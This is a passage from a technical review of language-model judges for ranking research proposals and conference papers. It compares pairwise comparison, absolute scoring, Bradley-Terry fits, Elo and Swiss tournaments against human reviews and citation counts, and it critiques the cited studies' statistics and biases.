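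The ranker often disagreed with an expert about the proposals themselves. Si chose 49 by hand from everything the model had generated, and only 17 of those were also on the ranker's list. (The paper's breakdown by topic adds up to 18.) That overlap is still well above chance, since two random selections from about 200 proposals per topic would share only about two. The 79 expert reviewers seem to have preferred the list chosen by hand. They gave it a mean overall score of 5.34 out of 10, against 4.85 for the ranker's list and 4.68 for ideas written by researchers. It also scored slightly higher than the ranker's list on novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The half-point difference in overall score is only suggestive, since a simple test on the published averages for each proposal gives a p-value of about 0.06.

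A more direct test produced poor results. Si and colleagues took the quarter of the study's ideas with the highest review scores and the quarter with the lowest, then checked whether a judge's own scores placed each idea in the correct half. Leaving out the ideas in between should have made this easier.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairwise comparison | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, absolute scoring | 51.7% |
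| GPT-4o, pairwise comparison | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o, absolute scoring | 50.0% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 43.3% |

All five percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 ideas. If that was its size, Claude agreed with the reviewers on only one more idea when comparing than when scoring, and GPT-4o agreed on three fewer, which is no evidence for either method. The human scores were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on 56.1% of ideas, compared with 71.9% for the ICLR papers. Reviewers evidently find it hard to judge an idea before anyone has carried it out, and their disagreement limits how well a model can match their scores.

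### A re-test on full papers

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) ran a more reliable test of Si's pairwise judge in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, using 200 papers from ICLR 2024 and 200 from NeurIPS 2024. The judge read papers on any subject instead of proposals, and predicted which of two had the higher review score.

They also trained a much simpler alternative on earlier papers and their scores. SPECTER2, an existing model for scientific text, turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. A small neural network then learns to convert these lists into scores, so that the difference between two papers' scores predicts which one reviewers preferred. Training took at most 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

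| | ICLR accuracy | ICLR rho | NeurIPS accuracy | NeurIPS rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si's judge | 54.8% | 0.145 | 55.2% | 0.064 |
| Trained predictor | 58.3% | 0.236 | 58.5% | 0.244 |

The predictor did better at both conferences without reading past the abstract. With 200 papers, the margin of error on each rho is about ±0.14, so the predictor's lead at ICLR alone could be due to chance, but a similar lead at NeurIPS makes that less likely. The judge's two NeurIPS figures are somewhat inconsistent, since 55.2% accuracy over all pairs would normally correspond to a rho of about 0.16.

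Hoepner and colleagues also tested absolute scoring on ICLR 2024 papers, using The AI Scientist's reviewer. Its scores had an ordinary (not rank) correlation of 0.161 with the human means, compared with 0.330 for the predictor and 0.412 for a single human reviewer. The pairwise judge's rho of 0.145 is about as low. The two figures are different kinds of correlation and the systems used different prompts, so this isn't a clean test of the methods, but pairwise comparison shows no visible advantage here either.

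Hoepner and colleagues call the judge's performance comparable to that in the original study. It is close to the 53.3% on that study's own ideas but far below the 71.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on ICLR 2024 papers.

### Why the accuracy fell

Part of the drop comes from the choice of pairs. Si and colleagues always compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, so their accuracy figure is an AUC. To rank a whole pool, a judge must also compare accepted papers with each other and rejected papers with each other, and those pairs tend to be closer in quality. In a pool of ten papers with four acceptances, only 24 of the 45 pairs match an accepted paper with a rejected one. A judge that could tell accepted from rejected papers perfectly, but knew nothing else about them, would score 100% on Si's test but average 77% on all 45 pairs, because it would have to guess the other 21.

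By a rough calculation, pair selection explains perhaps six of the 17 points between 71.4% and 54.8%. If human scores and the judge's impressions both follow bell curves, and the conference accepts the top 39% of papers by score, a judge that is right on 71.4% of accepted-versus-rejected pairs would be right on about 65% of random pairs. Real decisions follow scores less strictly, which would make the difference smaller. Sampling error could explain a few more of the 17 points, since with 200 papers the true accuracy might be as high as 59%.

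The Swiss system makes the judge's task even harder because it pairs papers with similar records. The pairs get closer as the rounds go on, so the judge's accuracy should fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 71.4% accuracy was measured on a kind of pairing that a Swiss tournament produces mostly by chance.

Hoepner and colleagues suggest that Si's papers were easier to compare because they were all about language models. Their results offer little support for this. When they trained separate predictors for the five most common topics at ICLR, accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 59.9%, compared with 59.4% for a single predictor trained on all topics. But each separate predictor had less training data, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the narrower topic.

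A newer test in *Kurate Paper Rankings* (Oderbolz and Hafner, 2026) avoids that problem. It evaluated Kurate, a service that ranks preprints using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test compared each ICLR 2026 paper in its samples with 30 others, drawn either from all topics (3,854 papers) or only from the same topic (1,456 papers). Oderbolz and Hafner ranked papers by the share of comparisons won and measured the correlation with a human ranking that sorted papers by decision, then by mean score. Rho was 0.55 with mixed topics and 0.54 within topics. Comparing papers across topics therefore doesn't seem to be harder for current models, although it might have been for an older one.

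The switch from proposals to full papers is harder to assess. Full papers contain results, which should help the judge. Hoepner and colleagues' predictor did slightly better at ICLR with a title and abstract (59.4%) than with only a summary of the paper's problem and proposed solution (57.1%). But a language model might compare two short proposals in a uniform format more easily than two long papers. Neither study had the same judge compare the same pairs in both formats.

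The judge may also have changed. Hoepner and colleagues say it was Si's reviewer but do not name the model, and Si's three candidate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points. Memorised decisions could explain part of that difference. According to the developers' published dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024, three months after ICLR announced its decisions, while the data for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus ended in 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the three, was therefore the only one that could have seen the outcomes. If it recognised some papers, its 71.4% accuracy overstates its judgement even on accepted-versus-rejected pairs.

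Kurate also scores papers one at a time, so Oderbolz and Hafner could test both methods on the same papers with the same models. Absolute scoring did clearly better. Scores from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 reached a rho of 0.71 with the human ranking, compared with 0.55 for the share of comparisons won. A single reviewer reached 0.68, which is slightly too high because that reviewer may have influenced the decision. More comparisons would probably not have closed the gap, since the pairwise rankings barely improved after about 15 opponents per paper. Using TrueSkill, a rating system that accounts for each opponent's strength, did not help either.

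Oderbolz and Hafner work for a consultancy and were validating a vendor's product, but their result isn't obviously self-serving because it counts against two of the product's three ranking methods. Absolute scoring may have won partly because its scores were in tenths of a point, which can leave fewer ties than whole numbers.

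## Ranking whole conferences from millions of comparisons (2025)

The best result for pairwise comparison comes from a far larger experiment. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make millions of comparisons between papers to rank all the submissions to whole conferences, then accepted the papers at the top. The papers this method picked from the ICLR 2024 submissions had about as many citations as the ones ICLR accepted, and far more than the ones GPT-4o-mini picked by scoring each paper separately. The paper's figures don't support its claim that the ranking agrees with human decisions about as well as two human committees agree with each other.

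### From comparisons to a ranking

GPT-4o-mini made each comparison in one call, prompted to act as an area chair at a top conference who could select only one of two papers. The prompt included both papers' titles, abstracts, captions and main text, and listed novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications as criteria. The model wrote two sentences on each paper and then named its choice, with no option to call a tie. The pairs were random rather than chosen by the Swiss system.

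To turn the choices into a ranking, Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every paper i a hidden quality value βᵢ, and the chance that one paper beats another depends only on the gap between their values:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Papers with equal values each win half the time. The fit chooses the values that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

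L(β) = Σ [ y · log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(i beats j)) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 if paper i won and 0 if paper j won.

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and A never meets C. If p is the probability that A beats B, their four results contribute 3 · log p + log(1 − p) to the sum, which is largest when p is 3/4. The odds are then 3 to 1, so A's value is log 3, or about 1.10, above B's. B's value is above C's by the same amount. A's value is therefore about 2.20 above C's, which means odds of 9 to 1, or a 9 in 10 chance that A would beat C. The model can rank thousands of papers this way even though most pairs never meet.

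Real results are rarely this consistent. If A and C then meet four times and win twice each, no set of values matches all three results. The best fit gives A a 58% chance against B and a 67% chance against C, and gives B a 58% chance against C. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between the values are much smaller. At the best fit, every paper's expected number of wins equals its actual number (five out of eight for A), so a paper's value depends on how often it won and how strong its opponents were.

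The strength of opponents hardly mattered in this experiment, because each paper met hundreds of random ones and all papers faced similar opposition. Ranking papers by the share of comparisons they won should give nearly the same order as the Bradley-Terry model. The model is more useful when comparisons are few or the schedule gives some papers harder opponents. It also makes it easy to add papers late, since each new comparison only adds a term to the sum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a conference could take submissions all year and compare each one with those it already has.

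The fit determines only the gaps between papers' values. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, use the same model and note that adding a constant to every value leaves the fit unchanged. The values alone therefore don't determine which papers to accept. Zhang and colleagues accepted as many papers as the conference had, so their threshold matched its acceptance rate, and they filled the oral, spotlight and poster categories in the same way.

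### The papers it chose

The main test used 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, of which the conference had accepted 2,235. Withdrawn papers counted as rejected. Zhang and colleagues ran 3 million comparisons and looked up the citation counts of the top-ranked papers.

| Method of selection | Mean citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison by GPT-4o-mini | 20.00 |
| Human decisions | 19.36 |
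| Pairwise comparison, with each research area's share set to match ICLR's | 18.97 |
| Absolute scoring by GPT-4o-mini | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 8.56 |

Pairwise ranking's lead over human decisions, about 1,430 citations across 2,235 papers, is too small to mean much, because a single very popular paper can collect that many. Its lead over absolute scoring is about 19,200 citations, which is much harder to attribute to one or two lucky picks.

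The ranking needed many comparisons. After 1,000, it did no better than random selection, as expected when about three-quarters of the papers would not yet have appeared in any comparison. Mean citations then rose steadily until about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, before rising more slowly and levelling off near 20.

Zhang and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of all possible pairs are enough for a good ranking. They count each pair in both orders, so 2% of the ICLR 2024 pairs is about a million comparisons. They also cite a theorem by Negahban, Oh and Shah, which guarantees an accurate fit once the number of random comparisons exceeds 12 · n · log n, where n is the number of papers. This threshold is roughly 760,000 for ICLR 2024. Beyond it, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the theorem's limit on the error.

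With 3 million comparisons, each paper appears in about 840 of them, and the random error in its share of wins is under two percentage points. The ranking therefore measures GPT-4o-mini's preferences precisely, but if those preferences differ from reviewers', more comparisons won't reduce the difference.

The 3 million calls cost an estimated $1,350, or about 19 cents per paper. That is less than the 25 to 50 cents that Lu and colleagues paid for each GPT-4o review, and it seems too little for comparisons of full papers. When GPT-4o-mini came out, OpenAI's discounted price for large batches was $0.075 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, $0.00045 per comparison would buy at most 6,000 tokens, or about 4,500 words. That is roughly the main text of one conference paper, and each prompt was supposed to hold two. Either the program shortened the papers or the estimate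 is too low. Epstein and colleagues paid $120 for 20,000 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, about 13 times as much per comparison, although they cut each paper to its first ten pages.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on ICLR 2023 and on two smaller conferences, EMNLP 2023 (language processing) and CoRL 2023 (robotics). For the smaller two they used only accepted papers, which were few enough to compare every pair in both orders. This took 3,871,056 calls for EMNLP and 39,006 for CoRL. They tried to separate EMNLP's main-track papers from those in its less prestigious Findings track, and CoRL's talks from its posters. At all three conferences, papers ranked into the higher group had more citations on average than those in the lower one.

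### An uneven contest with scoring

The gap between 20.00 and 11.41 is not decisive evidence that comparison beats scoring, because Zhang and colleagues used far more model calls for the tournament. For absolute scoring, GPT-4o-mini wrote three independent reviews of each paper, and a fourth call merged them into a single rating from 1 to 10. This took about 28,600 calls in all, and the tournament used about 105 times as many.

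A fairer comparison would use the ranking after about 28,600 comparisons, when each paper had appeared in only eight. Mean citations were still climbing then, so the ranking's lead would have been smaller and might have disappeared. The budgets could also be matched by using 3 million calls to score every paper about 420 times. Averaging those scores would probably help, because Huang and Zhou found that GPT-4o-mini's scores vary considerably from run to run.

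Score compression put the scoring method at a further disadvantage. Most of the merged ratings were 6 or 7, and ICLR accepted 31% of papers, so the acceptance line almost certainly fell inside a large group of tied papers. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose among ties. Breaking ties without regard to quality is no better than choosing at random within the group, so it pulls the average towards the 8.56 of random selection. Averaging the three reviewers' scores instead of using a merged rating would have broken many ties without extra reviews, as would asking for scores in tenths of a point, as in the test where Oderbolz and Hafner found absolute scoring ahead.

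The final version of the paper adds two more models, each with over a million comparisons. The papers that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose averaged 18.3 citations, and those that Claude 3 Haiku chose averaged 16.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparison holds across models. But they compare both averages with the same 11.4, which comes from GPT-4o-mini's scores. Neither new model scored the papers, so the test shows that all three models can build a useful ranking by comparison, but not whether Gemini and Claude would have done as well by scoring.

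The experiment shows that a very large number of cheap comparisons can produce a fine-grained ranking from a model whose ratings are nearly all 6 or 7, but it can't show that comparing is the better method for a given budget.

### Agreement with human decisions

The ranking selected 41.0% of the papers that ICLR 2024 accepted. Zhang and colleagues call this "roughly on par" with the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where the second committee accepted 48.0% of the papers that the first had accepted.

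The comparison does not correct for chance. Choosing 31.2% of papers at random would, on average, pick 31.2% of those the conference accepted, so GPT-4o-mini's ranking beat chance by only ten percentage points. The NeurIPS committees accepted 22.7% of papers, so their 48.0% is about 25 points above chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and the published decisions contain everything needed to calculate it. The three accepted categories are merged here.

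| | Ranking accepts | Ranking rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR accepted | 918 | 1,317 | 2,235 |
| ICLR rejected | 1,317 | 3,606 | 4,923 |
| Total | 2,235 | 4,923 | 7,158 |

The ranking and the conference agree on 918 + 3,606 papers, or 63.2%. Chance agreement is 0.312² + 0.688², or 57.1%, so kappa is (0.632 − 0.571)/(1 − 0.571) = 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.15 for ICLR 2023, where the ranking accepted 42.2% of the papers the conference accepted. Kappa for the human committees at NeurIPS was about 0.34.

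The different acceptance rates don't explain the shortfall. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the NeurIPS committees had also accepted every rejected paper that an area chair had marked as a candidate for moving up. The acceptance rate would have been 34.4%, a little above ICLR's, and one committee would have accepted 57.3% of the papers that the other accepted. At ICLR's rate, committees with the same kappa would share about 55% of their accepted papers, which is the figure to compare with 41.0%.

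Agreement is also weak on other measures. The ranking's values correlated with mean reviewer scores at 0.24 for ICLR 2024 and 0.27 for ICLR 2023. Its balanced accuracy on the 2024 decisions works out to 57%, while Lu and colleagues reached 65% on ICLR 2022 with absolute scoring by GPT-4o, a larger model. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the method on ICLR 2025 papers with models from three other families or generations, and kappa was again low, between 0.13 and 0.17.

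The ranking correlates with ICLR's decisions. The papers accepted by rank included 52% of those ICLR chose for talks, 47% of the spotlights, 39% of the posters and 27% of the papers ICLR rejected.

The claim of human-level consistency is closer to the truth for orals and spotlights. The ranking and ICLR each put 449 papers in these categories, and 59 papers were in both groups, compared with about 28 expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.07. The human standard is low, though, since the NeurIPS committees' agreement on orals and spotlights was only 8% better than chance.

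Page headers could also have inflated the agreement. The final PDF of an accepted ICLR paper is labeled at the top of each page as published at the conference, while a rejected paper is still labeled as under review. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the PDFs from the conference's public site and don't describe removing these labels. Any effect was probably small, because their text extraction may have dropped the labels, and a model that relied on them would have agreed with ICLR far more often.

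### Fields, topics and institutions

The ranking differed from reviewers partly in favouring applied work and rejecting most theory, by similar margins in both years of ICLR.

| Research area | Human 2024 | Ranking 2024 | Human 2023 | Ranking 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Robotics | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Societal considerations | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

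The figures are the shares of each area's papers that were accepted. Optimization, another mathematical area, fell from 0.31 to 0.12 in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may favor applications because they learn from web text full of practical material, and that they may struggle to follow difficult mathematics. The instruction to GPT-4o-mini to consider practical implications may also contribute, since a theorem about learning often has none that an author can point to. Running the same comparisons without the words "practical implications" would be a simple way to measure their effect, but nobody seems to have tried it.

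Random pairing lets any such preference affect many comparisons. ICLR sorts papers into 20 areas, so most comparisons are between papers from different areas, and a theory paper can lose hundreds of them because of its subject. A conference could avoid this by giving each area its own quota. Zhang and colleagues did so in one version of the ranking, which lowered the mean number of citations per paper from 20.00 to 18.97. Quotas don't correct preferences within an area, such as favoring more applied papers in optimization.

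The ranking also seems to favour crowded topics. Zhang and colleagues converted each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the most similar abstract at the same conference. The papers GPT-4o-mini ranked highest were closer to their nearest neighbours than the papers human reviewers put in the same category. The difference was statistically significant for the top category at ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2024 and for the main track of EMNLP 2023, but not for talks at CoRL or NeurIPS 2023, where the samples were smaller.

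Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible bias against novelty. But the measure reflects how many people are working on something similar, so a brilliant idea in a popular area scores as unoriginal. The field effect may also explain part of the result, if theory papers tend to have fewer close neighbours than applied ones. Repeating the measurement on the version with area quotas would separate the two explanations.

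At ICLR 2023, ten institutions accounted for 43.8% of the first authors in the ranking's top category, compared with 27.0% in the human one. For 2024, the shares were 37.2% and 26.7%. The categories are small, with 89 papers in 2023 and 86 in 2024, so the gaps are 39 papers against 24 and 32 against 23. The 2024 gap alone could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain both years together. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and found that the ranking's selections were more concentrated among institutions than the human selections at every conference they studied.

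The prompt had no field for authors' names or affiliations, so any bias GPT-4o-mini had towards these institutions would have been indirect. Large laboratories can afford bigger experiments, which may look like stronger evidence, and they tend to work on popular topics. The model might also recognise a well-known paper from its training data.

GPT-4o-mini's ranking was more concentrated than the human decisions, which may already have favoured famous institutions. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found that ICLR's area chairs were more likely to accept papers from the ten highest-ranked universities than other papers with the same reviewer scores. The advantage was equivalent to 0.15 points on the mean score. Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and MIT accounted for most of it, with advantages of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.31 points respectively.

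Comparison may not be the cause of these effects. Zhang and colleagues report them only for the ranking and for human decisions, and don't give the areas, topics or institutions of the papers that GPT-4o-mini selected by scoring. If the model simply prefers applied work from large laboratories, its scores would presumably show the same preference, though the many ties would make it harder to see.

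A preference of this kind matters more when one model judges every paper. A harsh or eccentric reviewer affects a handful of papers, but GPT-4o-mini's preference against theory affected every theory paper at the conference. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder worries that if a few models with similar preferences decide which papers succeed, researchers will start writing to suit those preferences.

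### What citations measure

The case for the ranking depends on citations, because the ranking agrees only weakly with reviewers. Citation counts have the advantage of not depending directly on reviewers' opinions, but a paper's count also reflects its field, its authors' reputation and how many people came across it.

Acceptance itself probably brings citations, because an accepted paper appears in the proceedings and its authors present it. Tran and colleagues looked for this effect at ICLR 2020, where mean reviewer scores and citation rates had a rank correlation of 0.46 across all submissions. The correlation was only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. Tran and colleagues conclude that most of the overall correlation exists because high-scoring papers are accepted and then benefit from the exposure.

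The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because splitting papers by decision also narrows the range of scores in each group, which lowers the correlation even if acceptance has no effect on citations. A rough calculation, assuming normal distributions and a strict cut-off by score, suggests that this alone would reduce the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.13 among posters and 0.35 among rejected papers. The narrower range could therefore explain the result for posters without any visibility effect, but the result for rejected papers leaves room for one. Huang and Zhou found higher correlations in a small sample from ICLR 2025, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, but their sample covered a wider range of scores because they had picked papers from across the whole scale.

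More selective conferences publish papers that get more citations, but *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that this needn't mean their reviewers are good at spotting important work. Authors may send papers they expect to attract little interest to less selective conferences, and a prestigious conference may make its papers more visible. Separating these explanations would require a conference to accept papers at random, which none is likely to agree to do.

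Any visibility effect would put the ranking at a disadvantage, though, because ICLR had rejected many of the ranking's choices but accepted every paper in the human selection. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the human average despite this counts in the ranking's favour.

The citation averages and the table of decisions together support the ranking up to a point. If 8.56 is the mean for all submissions, as it should be for a random selection, then the papers that ICLR rejected had about 18,000 citations in total. The 1,317 papers that only the ranking accepted are among them, so they averaged at most 13.7 citations each. The 918 papers that both ICLR and the ranking accepted must then have averaged at least 29. Most of the citations behind the ranking's high average therefore come from papers that human reviewers also accepted.

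The same arithmetic shows that the papers only the ranking accepted averaged about 1.1 more citations than the papers only ICLR accepted, even though the ranking's papers lacked the visibility of appearing at ICLR. Some of them will have appeared at other conferences later, which would have made up for part of that lost visibility. With area quotas, the ranking's average falls just below the human one, so its small lead seems to come from choosing papers in fields that get more citations.

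This also helps explain how a ranking can match reviewers on citations while agreeing with them so little. Popular topics attract citations, and GPT-4o-mini favoured papers with many close neighbours. Reviewers may knowingly accept a careful proof that few people will cite. A judge that chose only by topic could do well on citations without assessing any paper's quality.

The papers also had at most about two years to collect citations, since ICLR 2024's submission deadline was in September 2023. Citation counts that early favour work that others can use immediately, and theoretical papers often take longer to be read.

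The remaining worry is that a model's training data might have revealed which papers became popular. OpenAI says GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023. It could include some ICLR 2024 submissions as preprints, but not the decisions, which came out in January 2024, or most of the citations. It would also reflect which subjects were fashionable in 2023, which human reviewers knew too.

The ICLR 2023 decisions came out nine months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. If the model had memorised them, it should have agreed with them much more closely than with the 2024 decisions. Kappa was 0.15 in one year and 0.14 in the other, so memory of decisions seems to have contributed very little. Results from Claude 3 Haiku suggest the same about memory of citations. Its training data ended in August 2023, before the ICLR 2024 deadline, and the papers it chose still averaged 16.8 citations,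 nearly twice the average for random selection.

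## Elo ratings and the effect of tournament format on a ranking

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results of a tournament at once. The Elo system, which comes from chess, instead updates two papers' ratings after each comparison between them, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Elo is easy to compute, but the final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons.

### The Elo update

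All papers start with the same rating, often 1500. Before papers A and B meet, their ratings R give A an expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the comparison, A's rating changes:

new R_A = R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of each rating update, and Huang and Zhou used the conventional value of 32.

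Two papers with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16. A paper rated 1400 has an expected score of only 0.24 against one rated 1600. If the lower-rated paper wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the other drops by the same amount. If the higher-rated paper wins, each rating moves by about 8 points.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose two papers, A and B, start at 1500, meet twice and win once each. If A wins the first meeting, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. B then gains 17.5 points for winning the second as the lower-rated paper, and finishes on 1501.5 to A's 1498.5. If B had won first, A would finish ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the two papers equal values either way, because its log-likelihood is a sum over the results and doesn't depend on their order.

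Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but a paper stays the same throughout a tournament. By a rough calculation for evenly matched papers, each new comparison reduces the influence of earlier ones by about 4.6%. After 25 comparisons, the first result counts about a third as much as the last. This loses only a little information, since 25 results weighted this way are about as informative as 22 weighted equally.

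Huang and Zhou fixed their pairs in advance but updated the ratings in the order the model's answers came back. They acknowledge that a Bradley-Terry fit would have been better. Nobody can now run that fit on their results, because they kept the final ratings but not the individual verdicts.

### Two tournaments with 11,513 papers

Huang and Zhou ran an Elo tournament and a Swiss tournament on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had scores. GPT-4o-mini compared the papers by title and abstract and could call a tie. The Elo tournament paired papers at random and used 143,912 comparisons, an average of 25 per paper. The Swiss tournament had 14 rounds and used 80,584 comparisons.

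Each Swiss round adds 0, 0.5 or 1 to a paper's total, so a tournament of R rounds allows at most 2R + 1 different totals. Fourteen rounds allow 29, but only 23 occurred. On average 501 papers shared each total, and the largest group had 2,404. As a result, 14.8% of all pairs remained tied.

The ties also affected the acceptance decisions, which covered the 8,655 papers that authors had not withdrawn. The base-rate-matched threshold fell among 1,819 papers with the same Swiss total. Going by the reviewers' mean scores, 1,123 of these belonged below the threshold and 696 above it.

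Giving every paper a different point total would take at least 5,756 rounds, 411 times as many as Huang and Zhou ran. This limit comes from ranking papers by points rather than from Swiss pairing. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same results would separate many of the tied papers without any more calls to the language model.

The Swiss ranking had a rho of 0.113 with the human scores, compared with 0.142 for Elo. Huang and Zhou attribute much of the Swiss system's weakness to its limited number of totals, which produces ties. But ties have little effect on rho, because a ranking that matched the human one perfectly except for these ties would still have a rho of at least 0.98.

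Ties can do more damage to decisions. A judge who was right about every paper outside the block but had to split the block at random would misplace about 860 papers and have a kappa of 0.79 instead of 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ties made no visible difference. Kappa at the matched threshold was 0.078 for the Swiss tournament and 0.079 for Elo, which gave every paper a different rating.

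The gap between the formats was much larger on the smaller set of 232 papers. Elo reached a rho of 0.410 with 1,160 comparisons, while an eight-round Swiss tournament of about 930 comparisons reached only 0.080. Huang and Zhou suggest that pairing papers with similar records may have created local clusters, or that eight rounds were too few, but they haven't tested either explanation. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gap nearly disappeared in the larger tournaments, so this is weak evidence against the Swiss system.

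### More comparisons per paper

Huang and Zhou first ran the large Elo tournament with 15 comparisons per paper, then added 57,565 comparisons to reach 25 per paper. This raised the number of calls by 67%, but rho rose only from 0.132 to 0.142, and kappa at the matched threshold fell from 0.084 to 0.079.

The rankings after 15 and 25 comparisons correlated with a rho of 0.811. That overstates how repeatable the ranking is, because the longer run includes every comparison from the shorter one. A rough model that accounts for this overlap, and for the extra weight Elo gives to later results, suggests a rho of only about 0.6 between two separate runs of 25 comparisons. A paper's exact place therefore depends considerably on which opponents it happened to draw and how the language model happened to answer.

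Under the same model, even unlimited comparisons would raise the correlation with human scores only to about 0.18, so most of the disagreement probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's preferences. Huang and Zhou also conclude that the number of comparisons was not the main limit.

Zheng and colleagues found larger benefits with a better judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to compare papers. They drew subsets of various sizes from 634 ICLR 2025 submissions and varied the share of possible pairs that the model compared. Averaged over 30 runs per setting, rho rose with both the number of papers and the share of pairs, but more with the number of papers. These effects partly overlap, because comparing the same share of pairs gives each paper more opponents in a larger set. At 5% of pairs, each paper has about 5 opponents in a set of 100 and about 32 in a set of 634.

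### When verdicts form a cycle

A judge might prefer paper A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such verdicts are non-transitive, and no ranking can agree with all three. Even a careful judge can produce them if different qualities stand out in different pairs. For example, A might beat B on originality, B might beat C on experiments, and C might beat A on clarity.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' preferences are non-transitive when they judge chatbot answers. They used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with answers from many chatbots. For each instruction, a judge compared three chatbots' answers in pairs, reading each of the three pairs in both orders.

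With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced non-transitive verdicts when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% however much the chatbots differed. If coin flips decided the three comparisons, they would form a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. Both models date from 2023, and the rates for research papers could be quite different.

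Position bias caused only some of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where swapping the order changed none of its choices. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity, and allowing ties increased both. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, counting points gives each paper one win and leaves them tied. A Bradley-Terry fit also gives them equal values, unless results against other papers separate them. The Elo ranking depends on the order of the comparisons. If all three papers start at 1500 and the results arrive in the order above, C finishes on 1500.8, B on 1500.7 and A on 1498.5. Starting the cycle at a different point would put a different paper first.

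Cycles do more harm when a method compares everything with a single reference. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often each beats one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 chatbots as the baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The model's ranking correlated with one based on human votes at a rho of 0.854, compared with 0.814 for AlpacaEval's. Correcting for judges' preference for long answers raised these figures to 0.964 and 0.950. The gains over AlpacaEval are small, equivalent to ordering four or five more of the 190 pairs of chatbots correctly.

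Zheng and colleagues applied eight aggregation rules to one set of their trained model's verdicts on papers. Four of the rules come from network analysis. They treat each verdict as a link between two papers and generally give more credit for beating a paper that has done well. The Thurstone-Mosteller model resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a bell curve. The two Bayesian versions of Bradley-Terry add prior assumptions about the papers' values.

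| Aggregation rule | Rho | Kappa | Top-20 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, maximum likelihood | 0.409 | 0.346 | 0.708 |
| Bradley-Terry, Bayesian (sampling) | 0.412 | 0.346 | 0.631 |
| Bradley-Terry, Bayesian (single best fit) | 0.412 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Thurstone-Mosteller | 0.409 | 0.339 | 0.606 |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 0.339 | 0.541 |
| Katz centrality | 0.410 | 0.317 | 0.456 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 0.317 | 0.458 |
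| HITS | 0.364 | 0.251 | 0.392 |

All the rules except HITS give almost the same overall ranking. The difference in kappa between Bradley-Terry and PageRank amounts to two decisions out of 634. Top-20 precision, which measures how well papers above the acceptance threshold fill the first 20 places, varies much more, but it covers so few papers that a handful of swaps near the top can change it considerably. Zheng and colleagues chose the maximum-likelihood fit because it had the best average across all their measures, and most of its lead comes from top-20 precision. They didn't test Elo or a simple share of wins.

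### Choosing the pairs

Random pairing is the simplest schedule because researchers can fix all the pairs in advance, but most pairs match papers from different fields.

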